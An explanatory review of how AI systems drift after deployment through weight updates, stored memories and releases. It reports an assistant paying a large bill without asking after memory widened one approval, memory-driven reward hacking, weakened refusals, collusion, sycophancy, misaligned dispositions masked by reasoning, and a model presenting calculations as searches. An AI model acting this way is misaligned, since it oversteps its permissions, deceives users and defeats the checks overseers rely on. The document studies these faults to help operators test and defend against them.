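With all of these remedies, the operator still has to test each new version for safety. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, instead try to prove in advance that every version whose weights fall within a certain region meets a stated requirement. The region is usually a box that sets a minimum and maximum value for each weight. If an update would move a weight outside its range, the operator sets it to the nearest permitted value. The proof then holds regardless of the training data or method.

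To check a box, the method follows the ranges through the network. If a weight lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and its input is 1, the result lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the next layer receives that range. The resulting output ranges let the method calculate the worst accuracy that any model in the box could have on a set of test examples. This takes at most four times as much computing as running the model once on those examples. A training procedure with a Lagrange multiplier then enlarges the box while the worst case remains acceptable. If there are several requirements, the operator can compute a box for each and keep the weights where all the boxes overlap.

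The method's weakness is that the calculated ranges can be much wider than the real ones. Suppose a later layer computes 2*h* − *h*, where *h* lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The result is *h*, so its true range is also 0.8 to 1.2, but the method treats the two terms as independent and gets 0.4 to 1.6. Such errors grow from layer to layer. In a deep network, the only boxes that pass may leave the early layers almost no room to change, and so almost no ability to learn.

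A bigger box isn't always more useful, either. In one experiment, the boxes that left the most room to learn the next task appeared early in the procedure, and later boxes were larger mostly in weights that hardly mattered. On a handwritten-digit problem, accuracy on the new digits rose from 20% with an ordinary box to 73% when the researchers used sample data from the new task to decide which weights needed room to change. An operator of a live system can't sample next month's requests, but last week's might be a reasonable substitute.

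Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues obtained useful guarantees for a small image network and for the last layer of larger ones. Their tests with language models covered hate-speech detection and sentiment analysis, where a large model turned each text into a list of numbers and only a simple classifier on top of it could change. Nobody has certified a region for a model that writes its own answers. The requirement would have to cover long sequences of words, and the ranges would have to pass through dozens of layers.

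Operators could use the method sooner on the classifiers that screen a chatbot's input and output, which also need regular updates as users find new ways around them. But the guarantee covers only average accuracy, so an operator would need a separate box for each important group of texts, and each added box would leave the classifier less room to learn.

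## Controlling what stored memories change

A certified box around the weights does not protect against behavior changes caused by memory, because stored memories can change what a system does without changing its weights. Models learn in training to follow instructions and continue patterns in the context window, so they can treat a stored sentence about what happened last month as guidance about what to do today.

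### One entry in three sessions

Suppose a property manager uses an assistant that can pay bills. In the operator's tests, the assistant always asked before paying.

1. A plumber sends a bill for £40. The assistant asks whether to pay it, and the manager, who is busy, replies that it needn't ask about this one. At the end of the session the system writes: "User does not want to be asked before paying repair bills."
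2. Two weeks later a locksmith's bill for £90 arrives. The system searches its store for entries about repair bills, finds the note and shows it to the model, which pays without asking. The manager doesn't notice. The system adds: "Paying repair bills without asking works well for this user."
3. In the third month, a contractor the firm has never used sends a bill for £4,000. Both entries come back, and the assistant pays.

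The weights are the same in all three sessions, and a test with an empty store would still show the assistant asking first. The damage happened when the memory was written and "this one" became "repair bills". The later entry is based only on the manager's silence, but it looks like independent confirmation to the model.

### Experience that weakens refusals

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls such changes misevolution, in which an agent's own experience makes it behave harmfully without an attacker or deliberately unsafe training data. In one experiment, a coding agent went through three rounds of a benchmark of ordinary software repairs and condensed its attempts into written strategies. The researchers then put these strategies in its context window and asked it for harmful programs. Its refusal rate was 54.4%, down from 99.4% without the strategies, and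 the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Since the strategies came from repairing software, someone reading them would probably have found only engineering advice. It isn't clear why they weakened refusals. They may have taught the agent to finish every job, or a page of coding notes may have made a request for malware look like another coding task. Shao and colleagues compared an agent that had the strategies with one that had no memory, so the result doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters to an operator because a filter that looks for harmful content wouldn't help in either case.

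The same paper describes reward hacking that needs no training. The agent's memory records which actions earned good feedback, and the agent repeats those actions even where they do harm. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and feedback followed by a new request. In one case, a user had been shot, and the agent responded with reassurance and advice to breathe deeply. The seven models they tested took the harmful shortcut in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the memory.

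Hand-written histories show how easily memory can mislead a model, but not how often real histories would. In a longer simulation that was closer to real use, a customer-service agent dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became unsafe. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as the way to earn good ratings. This was one run with a small test, but the sudden change differs from the gradual decline the researchers saw when models trained their own weights. If a single incident can make an agent unsafe, a good result at the last check is weak evidence that the agent will still be safe a week later.

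Some agents also save programs they have written, which can contain faults just as notes can. Shao and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task that invited them to build a tool, then a similar task with a security risk. On average across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, either because the tool was faulty or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. In a separate example, an agent built a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records, leaving in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

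Telling the agent that its memories are for reference only, and that it must decide for itself, helped somewhat. Successful attacks on the coding agent fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, and harmful shortcuts fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Operators should add such an instruction because it takes almost no effort. Even with it, though, the attacks succeeded about twenty times as often as before the agent had any memory.

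### When breaking the rule pays

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarded experience can override training meant to prevent a behaviour. They kept the weights fixed during the test and added each round's choices and rewards to the next round's prompt.

In their mathematics experiment, an agent could answer directly for a penalty of 0.2 or use a coding tool for a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earned a reward of 1.2 on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The researchers gave the agent up to five easy problems, then tested it on hard ones. They used GPT-4.1-mini and a small Qwen model, and trained two more versions of the Qwen model to use the tool.

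| Model | Tool use with no history | After five easy problems | Accuracy with no history | After five easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Trained on preferred answers | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The payoffs explain what the agents learned. Using the tool lowers the payoff by an extra 0.5, so on an easy problem it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by at least 42 percentage points (0.5/1.2). On a hard problem, 10 points are enough. Skipping the tool on easy problems is therefore sensible, but the agents wrongly carried the habit over to hard ones. This part of the work resembles real use fairly well. Tools take time and money to use, most jobs include long runs of easy tasks, and Mirtaheri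 and colleagues' agents also began to skip checks once they had retained experience. But the experiment measured a loss of competence, and the agents broke no safety rule.

The other experiments are more artificial. In one, eight copies of a model choose at the same time whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grows by 20% if enough of them collude and shrinks by 20% if too few do, while the capital of those who abstain stays the same. Colluding is therefore profitable on average when success is more likely than failure. When four colluders were enough, the model initially colluded 76.8% of the time without training against collusion, and 57.1% or 35.7% of the time with it, depending on the training method. Every agent then saw what all the others had chosen and earned. Over three rounds, collusion rose when two or four colluders were enough. When six or eight were needed, early failures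 drove the rate down, often nearly to zero.

The researchers fixed the reward for misconduct in advance, included no overseer in the game and showed everyone the full record. In the one run they describe in detail, the agents chose between sharing information and keeping it to themselves, and a model might not recognise that one option was forbidden. Real feedback is noisier, and many violations bring complaints instead of rewards. The closest real counterpart is a shared store that records what earned a good rating but not whether it was allowed, and an operator can avoid building one.

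Training also held up better in another of their tests, in which eight agents bargained over a number, some instructed to push it up and others to push it down. Over six rounds, the untrained models increasingly made proposals that didn't move the number in their assigned direction, while a model trained to keep to its role continued to do so. Repeating the current number counted as a violation, so some violations were probably no worse than ordinary compromise.

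### Memory and sycophancy

Stored information about a user may be enough to make a model more agreeable, even without a reward for agreeing. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes worsened the flattery in the GPT-4o update it withdrew, and controlled studies have since measured the effect.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. Five models then gave advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from an online forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person was in the wrong. The table gives the rate without context and the estimated change with context, in percentage points.

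| Model | No context | With the conversations | With the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it was based on. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which Jain and colleagues suspect mattered more than the information in the profile. An operator can change that instruction in minutes. Llama 4 Scout also became 15 points more sycophantic after conversations that had nothing to do with the user, so some of what looks like personalisation may be an effect of long context.

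*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Meta, separates these causes better. It counts agreement as inappropriate only where the user's claim called for correction. The study tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written for invented users. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement. When such a conversation came between the user's profile and the message, the increase was only 2.42 points.

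The smaller figures don't contradict the students' results, since the two studies used different definitions, prompts and models. Together, the studies suggest that memory often increases sycophancy, and that the size of the increase depends heavily on the model and on how the operator presents the profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their test as a stress test with synthetic users, not an estimate of how often this happens in deployment.

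*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much more alarming numbers. It tests 18 models for three faults: using irrelevant memories in an answer, deferring to the user's stored beliefs, and failing to use a memory that would help.

| Model | Irrelevant memory used | Sycophancy | Useful memory missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
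| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

The benchmark's design raises the figures in the first two columns. The researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept the most effective ones. They also gave each model three attempts and counted a failure if any of the three answers was bad. If a model fails 53% of cases by this measure, its failure rate for a single answer is between 22% and 53%, depending on how similar its three attempts are. For 97.8%, the range is 72% to 97.8%. These rates describe hard cases, and the average user would see fewer failures, so the benchmark is more useful for comparing models and remedies. In a control with other users' memories, the use of irrelevant memories fell by a factor of between 2 and 12, which confirms that the content of the memories matters.

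Part of the problem is what memory systems retrieve. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that they nearly always retrieve something, even for questions unrelated to anything in the store. The models then gave the retrieved text more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Adding memory lowered scores for appropriate personalisation by 26.2% to 61.1%. With GPT-4o-mini, the score was 83.1 without memory, 56.0 with simple retrieval and 41.9 with the more elaborate MEMOS. But MEMOS scored 77.9 on a test of remembering conversations, compared with 48.7 for simple retrieval, so an operator who chose a system by recall alone would have picked one of the worst for overusing memories.

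### Separating memory from repeated use

Unlike these studies, a randomised trial by Google DeepMind followed what happened to people as they used such a system. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another's had a summary of a survey the person had completed, and the third's had neither.

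People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and rated it as more competent and useful. These ratings rose about equally fast with and without memory, so memory can't explain the rise. The researchers attribute it mainly to repeated exposure. Since everyone in the trial used a chatbot, some of the rise could also come from taking part in a study.

Exploratory analyses did find two differences. The number of personal details in people's messages grew by about 0.25 per session with memory and 0.16 without personalisation. In a final task, people whose chatbot had memory also accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but not more of its impossible ones. The analyses were not corrected for the number of comparisons, so both findings need repeating.

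The trial measured people's attitudes and behaviour, while the sycophancy studies measured the models' answers, so the trial's null results don't show that memory leaves a chatbot's advice unchanged. They do give operators a reason not to assume that memory caused a rise in users' trust in the month after its launch. Trust may have risen anyway, and only comparison with a group without the feature can show whether memory made a difference. The trial also covered only five short sessions, so it can't show the effects of a year of accumulated memories.

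### Text memory or weight updates

Despite these faults, some people see text memory as the safer way for a system to learn. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. A day's work provides very little training data, and training on it usually either damages earlier abilities or changes almost nothing. The post predicts that models will use notes better as they improve, and reports that Claude ignores an irrelevant note that Kimi K2.5 always brings up.

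Storing memories as text also gives an operator more control. *Continual Learning in Token Space* points out that people can read a text memory, compare two versions, delete a line, restore an earlier copy or move the whole store to another model. But context windows fill up, and reasoning gets worse before they are full. A log that only grows also never condenses experience into something more useful.

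Steven Byrnes makes a more basic objection in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). He argues that a model reading its context can only choose among hypotheses it can already form, so a longer context won't help if the right idea lies far outside them. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* adds that learning through weight updates may be closer than people commonly assume.

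The answer probably depends on the task. The property manager's assistant needs to learn some facts and preferences, which fit in a short file. An agent that spends months on an unsolved research problem may need concepts that its weights don't contain. The direct comparisons, by Mirtaheri and colleagues and in *CLaaS*, used much shorter tasks. If weight updates turned out to have a large advantage on hard problems, competition might push developers towards them.

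An operator can both read and undo changes stored as text, and being able to undo them matters more for safety. The coding agent's strategies were readable, but reading them would probably not have revealed that they weakened refusals. Deleting them would have removed their influence from the next session. Operators should therefore prefer text where it works about as well as the alternatives.

Stored memories are easy to copy, which is convenient but also lets a bad entry affect many users. Suppose a bad entry raises the violation rate by 20 percentage points on the requests that retrieve it, and each user makes 20 such requests a day. The entry would cause four extra violations a day in one user's private store and 20,000 in a store shared by 5,000 users.

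Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* considers a worse case, in which one running copy of a model, called an instance, adopts a harmful goal in a rare situation that no test covered, then passes it to other instances through shared files or code, perhaps without intending to. The post's real example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a period often called itself MechaHitler on X. Instances could pick up the trait from public posts. Redwood Research thought deliberate spreading was still quite unlikely because the models were weak at planning and stealth, but expected the risk to grow. Of the company risk reports it examined, only the one on Anthropic's Claude Mythos discussed the problem. Nobody has shown a model strategically spreading a goal through a memory store, but the collusion experiment suggests that a bad habit can spread without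 any strategy.

### Running a memory store

Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that the best protection is to keep unsuitable memories out of the store or prevent their indiscriminate reuse. An operator can let the system save facts and preferences, along with any conditions the user attached. The system shouldn't turn one approval into a standing permission, record a user's opinion as a fact, or save its own theories about what earns good ratings. Programs need a security check before the system saves them and another when an agent reuses them for a different purpose.

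Asking a person to approve every entry doesn't work well. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) told agents to wait for their owner's approval, which stopped most deliberately harmful entries but also nearly all legitimate ones. It makes more sense to require approval only for entries that would change what the agent is allowed to do. The most important limits shouldn't depend on memory. For example, if the payment software itself requires confirmation above £100, a stored note can't remove that requirement.

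Each entry also needs a label that says where it came from and how far it applies. For the plumber's bill, a careful system would have stored this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Text | User said there was no need to ask about the plumber's £40 bill |
| Source | User's own words, first session |
| Applies to | This bill only |
| Expires | When the bill is paid |
| Earlier entries in view | None |

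The system would then have had nothing to retrieve for the locksmith. Under the same scheme, the entry about what "works well" would carry the label "agent's inference", and the operator could bar inferences from influencing payments. Expiry dates should suit the content. A record of an allergy can stay until the user changes it, while a travel plan should expire after the trip.

Private entries should stay with the user they concern. An entry should go into a shared store only after someone has removed personal details and checked that it holds for everyone. The system should also be able to answer a question without retrieving any memories. Strict filters can also block useful memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues required a similarity of at least 60% between memory and question, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but the models missed useful memories in 97% of cases. Using another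 model as the filter cut the use of irrelevant memories from 50% to 31% and lost few useful ones, but it hardly changed sycophancy. An automatically optimised prompt gave a better balance. It told the model to sort memories by relevance and never to treat the user's beliefs as facts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a question calls for factual correction.

Since the model and its store act together, the operator has to test them together. The operator should ask the model the same safety questions with an empty store, with realistic stores of different ages, with another user's store and with neutral text of the same length. The last two controls show whether a change comes from the memories or just from added text. The test should also include questions that need a memory, so that a system can't pass by ignoring its store.

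The number of stores matters as well as the number of questions. If 2% of stores cause serious trouble, a sample of 38, the number in the student study, has only a 54% chance of including at least one of them. A 95% chance requires 149 stores. Invented stores are cheaper than real ones and protect privacy, but they may lack entries that build on each other over months, like the manager's two notes. Running an agent through long simulated histories would produce some of these entries.

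When something does go wrong, deleting the faulty entry isn't enough. If the manager complained and the operator removed only the note from the first session, the note about what "works well" would remain. Restoring a store takes several steps:

1. Stop the system from writing new entries, and save the current store for the investigation.
2. Find when the faulty entry first appeared, and load a copy from before that time.
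3. Add back later entries that don't depend on the fault. The list of earlier entries in view makes this possible, because it shows which notes the system wrote while the faulty one was in its context.
4. Repeat any deletions that users have requested since the copy, or the restored store will bring back things they asked the system to forget.
5. Search for other copies of the faulty entry in summaries, shared stores and the files of other agents.
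6. Test the restored store with the model now in use, since the operator may have tested the old copy only with an earlier version.

If the operator has already trained the model on conversations that the faulty entry influenced, the model may have learned the same habit in its weights, and restoring the memory store won't remove it.

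## Testing, releasing and withdrawing one update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The fullest record is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which goes through the company's checks one by one. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

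### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI built its updates from many small adjustments, which staff tested separately and then combined. This update included changes to how the model used feedback and memory, as well as fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

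Small changes can add up like this without any unusual interaction. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are flattering, and three changes each double the odds. Each change alone raises the rate to about 2%. In a test of 200 prompts, that means about four flattering answers instead of two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. All three together raise the rate to about 7.5%. So an operator has to test the combined version, even if staff have carefully tested each change.

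Engineers made many candidate versions and picked the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. They compared these in an A/B test, a live trial in which some users get a new version while the rest keep the old one. One candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH by hand and thought it felt off. OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had opened a chat channel to discuss it. Either way, OpenAI gave more weight to good user metrics than to a warning from experienced testers.

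- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI started the rollout, and it finished on Friday.
- **Saturday and Sunday:** Staff watched early usage while users complained publicly about absurd praise. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began returning users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable.
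- **Tuesday 29 April:** Free users had the old version by morning, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

The old system prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. Willison compared it with the new one and quoted an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, who said the original had "unintended behavior effects". A prompt can be changed quickly because the weights stay the same, but this also meant the patch couldn't undo what the model had learned in training.

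ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI took about two days after the rollout ended to recognise the problem and nearly two more to finish withdrawing the update, although the new prompt reduced the harm in the meantime. Withdrawing the update faster would therefore have helped almost as much as detecting the problem sooner.

The version that OpenAI restored, a March update known as GG, was also sycophantic. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written on the Sunday that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. GG was one of those updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding.

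### What the checks could have caught

| Check | What it examined | Result | Could it have caught the flattery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality | Generally good | Only with a test for sycophancy, which the release process lacked |
| Safety tests | Mostly help for malicious users, plus topics such as suicide | Good | Unlikely, since the users at risk weren't malicious |
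| Use by experts | How the model felt in conversation | "Slightly off" | Yes, and to some extent it did |
| Live trial | Ratings, preferences, usage | Users liked it | No, because flattery improves these measures |

The live trial was the most misleading check because it measured users' approval, which the update had trained the model on. A good result was therefore almost guaranteed, and a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

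*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) simulated this kind of error. Harmful updates were 0.10 worse than the current version, but the evaluator scored updates 0.25 too high, so they looked 0.15 better. Each run contained ten updates, about half of them harmful. An approval rule that relied on the evaluator's scores approved at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 runs, and raising the sample from 5,000 to 80,000 didn't help.

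Lonkar proposes having a slower, more trusted method, such as careful human review, score a separate sample of answers from the same versions. The operator uses these scores to estimate the evaluator's bias and subtracts it, with an allowance for uncertainty. In the simulation, this rule approved no harmful updates, but with samples of 5,000 it rejected between a quarter and a half of the good ones. The simulation tested the statistical method without using real agents, and the rule would provide no protection if the reviewer also favored flattering answers.

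OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the numbers look good, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to describe known limitations when it announces an update. The new tests guard against the same fault recurring. Letting testers' judgement block a launch could also catch faults that nobody has named yet, but only if the company is willing to hold back a popular update. It remained under pressure to attract users, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo in October 2025 set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

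OpenAI also planned an optional early phase for users who want to give direct feedback. These volunteers probably notice more than average users do, but they may not resemble the people flattery harms most.

### A release procedure

An operator can put these lessons into a fixed order of work:

1. Freeze the candidate. Write down how much worse it may be on each safety measure and what will stop the rollout.
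2. Run a fixed regression set, the same prompts that earlier versions had to pass.
3. Run fresh prompts that nobody used to build or tune the candidate.
4. Give the same prompts to the version in use and to the reference version.
5. Have experienced testers use the candidate, with the power to block it.
6. Release it in stages, under the written stopping rules.
7. Keep a rollback ready that staff have already rehearsed.

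The regression set shows whether an old fault has returned, but developers come to know the set, and training may end up fitting it. Fresh prompts lose their value once someone changes the candidate in response to the results, so Lonkar requires a new sample for the changed version.

Lonkar also compares an update's usefulness with that of the version it replaces, but its safety with that of a fixed reference, to catch slow drift. The update should be more useful, and testing must show that it is not less safe by more than a stated margin. This safety requirement is stricter than checking for a significant difference, since a small enough test will rarely find one.

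In Lonkar's method, both versions answer the same *n* prompts, and each answer receives a score between 0 and 1. The operator takes the average difference and subtracts √(2 ln(1/*e*)/*n*), where *e* is the accepted chance of error. With 3,000 prompts and *e* = 5%, the deduction is 4.5 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 60,000 prompts. The formula covers the worst case, where the versions may differ on every prompt. If they differ on only 2% of prompts, a standard approximation gives a 1-point deduction with about 540 prompts.

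Recent conversations are a good source of fresh test prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed such use and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the candidate model write the next answer. Automated graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looked for new kinds. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 to compare their predictions with what happened after release.

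When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Both figures are for disallowed content, the only area where both methods applied. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A model classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same as for real traffic, compared with nearly 100% of conventional tests.

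For GPT-5.4, though, the method was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same, and it was more accurate for just 11 of the 20 categories. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents the result as a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and live environments, which engineers can reduce. More fundamentally, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000.

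Replaying conversations suits a system that learns from users, because its operator always has recent ones. Replaying them might have exposed HH's flattery if a grader or the audit had checked for it. But this method regenerates only one answer at a time, so it can't show how weeks of flattery affect a user.

### Measuring how much a version has changed

A comparison of two violation rates can miss a lot of change. If the old version breaks a rule on 10 of 1,000 prompts and the new one breaks it on 10 different prompts, both have a rate of 1%. *RADE* therefore proposes a drift statistic, the share of requests whose outcome differs between versions:

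*D* = Pr(*g*_old(*x*) ≠ *g*_new(*x*)).

Here *g* is the type of outcome for request *x*, such as answering, refusing, passing the request to a person or approving an action. In the example, if the outcome is whether the rule was broken, *D* is 2%. Some changes are improvements, so *D* alone can't show whether the update is worse, but the operator can read the requests whose outcomes changed. *D* also misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same, so an operator has to score the content as well. For example, HH and its predecessor would both have "answered" a user who asked about a bad business plan, so *D* would be zero even if HH's answer were much more flattering.

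Randomness also produces differences. If a model refuses a borderline request half the time, two runs of the same version will give different results on it half the time. If such requests make up 10% of the test set, *D* is 5% even though nothing has changed. The operator needs to run the old version twice and subtract the disagreement between those two runs from *D*.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, builds a method around this comparison. Kaplan treats a safety test like a laboratory scale, which has to read zero when empty and give the right reading for a known weight. In place of known weights, Kaplan used known amounts of harmful training, fine-tuning two small open models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The models then answered questions about whether they would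 seek more resources than a task needed, accept being stopped, and refuse harmful requests.

The test showed little bias when nothing had changed. Across 40 versions, the difference between two samples from the same version was typically about 3 percentage points in either direction, but positive and negative differences largely cancelled out, leaving an average of 0.6 points. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the test could reliably detect a change of about 3 points in a model that nearly always gave the acceptable answer. For less consistent models, the change had to be 6.5 to 11 points. The model's randomness caused most of the noise and the automated scorer only 2% to 16%, so adding questions would help more than improving the scorer.

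The doses revealed a problem with reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The table gives the percentage-point change in Qwen3.5 9B's acceptable answers to the questions about seeking resources.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

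With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful data looked unchanged. With reasoning off, the same weights did far worse, and readings of the model's internal activity also showed a steady change. About 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change in this version. An operator who tests with full reasoning and later shortens it to save money would therefore be running an untested configuration. The safe course is to test every setting that users may get, and to test with reasoning off even if users will never get that setting.

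A single overall score would also have hidden the change. In a preliminary run across seven traits, the fully harmful version scored only 2.6 points lower overall, which was within the noise, but about 18 points lower on seeking resources.

Kaplan compared each harmful version with one trained on correct answers to the same questions, because fine-tuning itself changes a model. A live operator could do the same by training one candidate with the new user feedback and one without. This takes extra computing, but it would show whether the feedback caused a change, which OpenAI had to work out after the release. The same share of harmful data can affect models differently, however. At 75% harmful data, the other model, Llama 3.1 8B, lost 18.6 points, compared with 30.4 for the first. Kaplan also didn't test updates from a live product or models that deliberately behave well when they recognise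 a test.

Trivial choices in training and testing can shift scores too. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two harmless sets of instructions. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which control arbitrary details such as the order of the examples, and tested 150 saved versions of the models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, one Llama model complied with 73% or 82% of the requests depending on the seed. Repeated tests of a single model also gave different results, which varied more after fine-tuning. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, made the Llama models' scores worse on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

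This noise matters most when an operator draws conclusions about a training method. If a safeguard seems to cut harmful answers by nine points, the drop may be due to a lucky random seed. Differences between seeds matter less for a release decision, because the operator can test the exact checkpoint that users will get. But each new checkpoint needs its own test, even if it comes from the same training recipe. Each test should be run several times with the sampling settings used in the live system.

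Comparing low violation rates takes an especially large test. Kaplan calculates that a test needs about 4,000 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.4% and 0.9%. Answers to six wordings of one question don't count as six independent answers, so a test that uses rewordings needs more answers in total.

### How large the first stage should be

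Suppose the first stage of a rollout produces *n* independent responses and none breaks the rule. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so higher rates are implausible. After 3,000 responses with no violations, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%.

A small group of users can see frequent violations even when the overall rate is 0.1%. If the violations affect only 2% of users, the rate within that group could be as high as 5%. The experiments on training from user ratings produced this kind of model, which manipulated a few users and treated nearly everyone else properly. If the operator can't identify the group in advance, showing with the same confidence that its rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 responses to its members, and so about 150,000 in total.

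The operator should also count the users the responses come from. If 100 users write 30 messages each, there is a 13% chance that none of those users belongs to the affected 2%. Some important groups are much smaller. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put this at 560,000 people, yet a first stage with 3,000 users would include about two of them. Such groups need dedicated tests before release, because a small random sample would include too few of their members to reliably reveal harm.

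Many systems already produce some violations, so the stopping rule has to allow for them. Suppose the version in use breaks a rule in 0.5% of responses and the highest acceptable rate is 1%. The operator could set the rollout to stop if more than 25 of the first 3,000 responses contain a violation. An unchanged system would produce about 15 violations and trigger a stop less than 1% of the time. An update with a 1% violation rate would trigger a stop about 79% of the time, and one with a 1.5% rate almost always would. An update with a 3% rate would usually reach its 26th violation after fewer than 900 responses, and the rollout could stop then.

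Staff can watch this count continuously without causing extra false alarms, because they stop only when it passes 25. If they recalculated an ordinary confidence interval every hour and stopped at the first bad one, chance would eventually stop many good updates. Lonkar warns against this and also asks for a written record of who has the authority to stop the rollout and exactly which version users received. The candidate mustn't learn during the trial, or the operator would no longer be watching the version that passed the tests. In a loop like Cursor's, each new checkpoint is a new candidate.

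A randomly chosen comparison group of users should stay on the old version throughout. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's time in service than between successive models, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed system prompts along the way. If developers compare this week's new version with last month's old one, they could mistake such a change for an effect of the update.

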